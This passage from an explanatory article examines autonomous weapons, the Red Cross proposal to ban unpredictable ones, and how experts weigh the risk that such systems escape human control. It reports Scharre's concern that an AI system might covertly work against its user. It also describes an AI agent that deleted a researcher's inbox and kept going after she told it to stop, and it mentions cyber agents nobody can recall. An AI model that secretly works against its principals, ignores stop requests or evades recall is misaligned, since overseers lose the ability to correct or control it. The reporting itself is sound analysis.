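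The supporters also have interests. A country that cannot afford swarms of autonomous weapons gives up little by banning them, and it gains if richer neighbours have to ban them too. The size of the majority is therefore evidence of how many governments want rules, but not of how many have studied the risk and found it serious.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to Anews, a Turkish news site, and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome the lowest common denominator. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity, and pointed to a vote in October in which 163 states had supported negotiations. That vote was in a UN General Assembly committee, where no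 single country has a veto.

### A ban on unpredictable weapons

Much of the Geneva debate concerns law and morality, but one of the Red Cross's proposals deals directly with control. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has described a weapon as unpredictable if its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. Its proposed restrictions on other weapons include limiting where and for how long they operate, and requiring that a person be able to supervise them and step in.

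The organisation's main job is to protect the victims of war, and it worries about unpredictable weapons chiefly because they may hit civilians. Its proposal is not evidence that it expects weapons to turn on their makers. But a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot be sure it will spare his own troops, so a rule written to protect civilians would also protect soldiers.

The ban would be easiest to apply to extreme cases. If an army let a language model choose targets and nobody could explain its choices, the weapon would probably be illegal. The Harpy is harder to classify because its crew knows that it will attack a radar, but not which one. It might count as predictable over a desert where the only radars belong to the enemy, and as unpredictable near a civilian airport.

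The proposal would do less to prevent runaway interactions, because two fleets that are each fully predictable on their own can still trigger attacks from each other.

The word "sufficiently" also does not specify how much understanding is enough. A weapon could behave as expected in 99.9 per cent of tests and still produce mostly false alarms, as the Patriot arithmetic showed. The government experts would have to decide whether to judge predictability by the share of correct decisions, the worst plausible failure, or both.

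### How experts divide

People who fear that weapons could escape human control worry about different things. Altmann and Sauer worry about opposing swarms that trigger each other, and Dubber and Lazar about cyber agents that nobody can recall. Scharre worries that an AI system might secretly work against its user. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he calls this a new kind of insider threat and says that armies will need new ways to test and monitor AI because of it.

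Scharre wrote this in March, before the Hugging Face attack, and relied mostly on laboratory tests. He also mentioned a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent quickly deleted her inbox and kept going when she asked it to stop. This is a small, harmless example of failing to correct a system in time, but it doesn't show that the agent had a hidden goal.

He supports faster adoption of military AI, which makes his warning more persuasive than it would be from someone who wanted a ban. He thinks that armies need rules because they want their weapons to work, and that slow bureaucracy holds back military AI far more than ethical concerns do. He argues that the loss of trust in Patriot after the two fratricides of 2003 did more damage than the incidents themselves, because the US military then effectively stopped using it for the rest of the invasion.

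A second group thinks that ordinary mistakes and human misuse deserve more attention than rebellion. Gallego's letter and Amodei's statement reflect this view. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a related problem in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He argued that if an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not foresee the decision, or the commander, who did not make it, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. This problem can arise even if the weapon does not disobey its owners. Critics reply that a commander who launches a weapon he cannot predict is responsible for taking that risk.

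Others think autonomy could make force more precise. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because it feels no fear or anger and does not have to shoot first to protect itself. The June memorandum likewise says that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", though this is a hope rather than a finding, since the government also wants to buy these weapons.

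These groups disagree less than they seem to, because a weapon can be more accurate on average and still have a worse possible failure. Suppose soldiers choose the wrong target in 2 per cent of 10,000 attacks, or 200 times. Machines that are normally wrong 1 per cent of the time would make 100 mistakes. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a shared software fault causes 2,000 more mistakes before anyone stops the machines, their expected total is 120, still below the soldiers' 200, but their worst case is 2,100.

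Someone who wants to save the most lives on average would choose the machine, but a government that fears the worst case might not, particularly if 2,000 wrong attacks in a day could start a war. The choice also depends on numbers nobody has published, including how often soldiers and machines choose the wrong targets in combat.

### What surveys ask

Public opinion is hostile to autonomous weapons, but surveys provide little evidence about fear of losing control of them. Around the end of 2020, Ipsos polled roughly 19,000 adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. About six in ten were opposed. The opponents' main concerns could apply even to weapons that work perfectly: about two-thirds said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half said that the weapons would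 be unaccountable.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. In a 2016 experiment with American respondents, Horowitz found that support for autonomous weapons rose when the question described them as protecting US troops or as being developed by other countries. Answers that change this easily are a poor guide to how people would react in a real war, when both conditions would usually hold.

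In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of them how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10 per cent, which is high for such an outcome. But people who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects, and those most worried may have been more willing to take part. The question also covered every route to disaster, so the answers don't show how much of the 10 per cent, if any, involved military systems.
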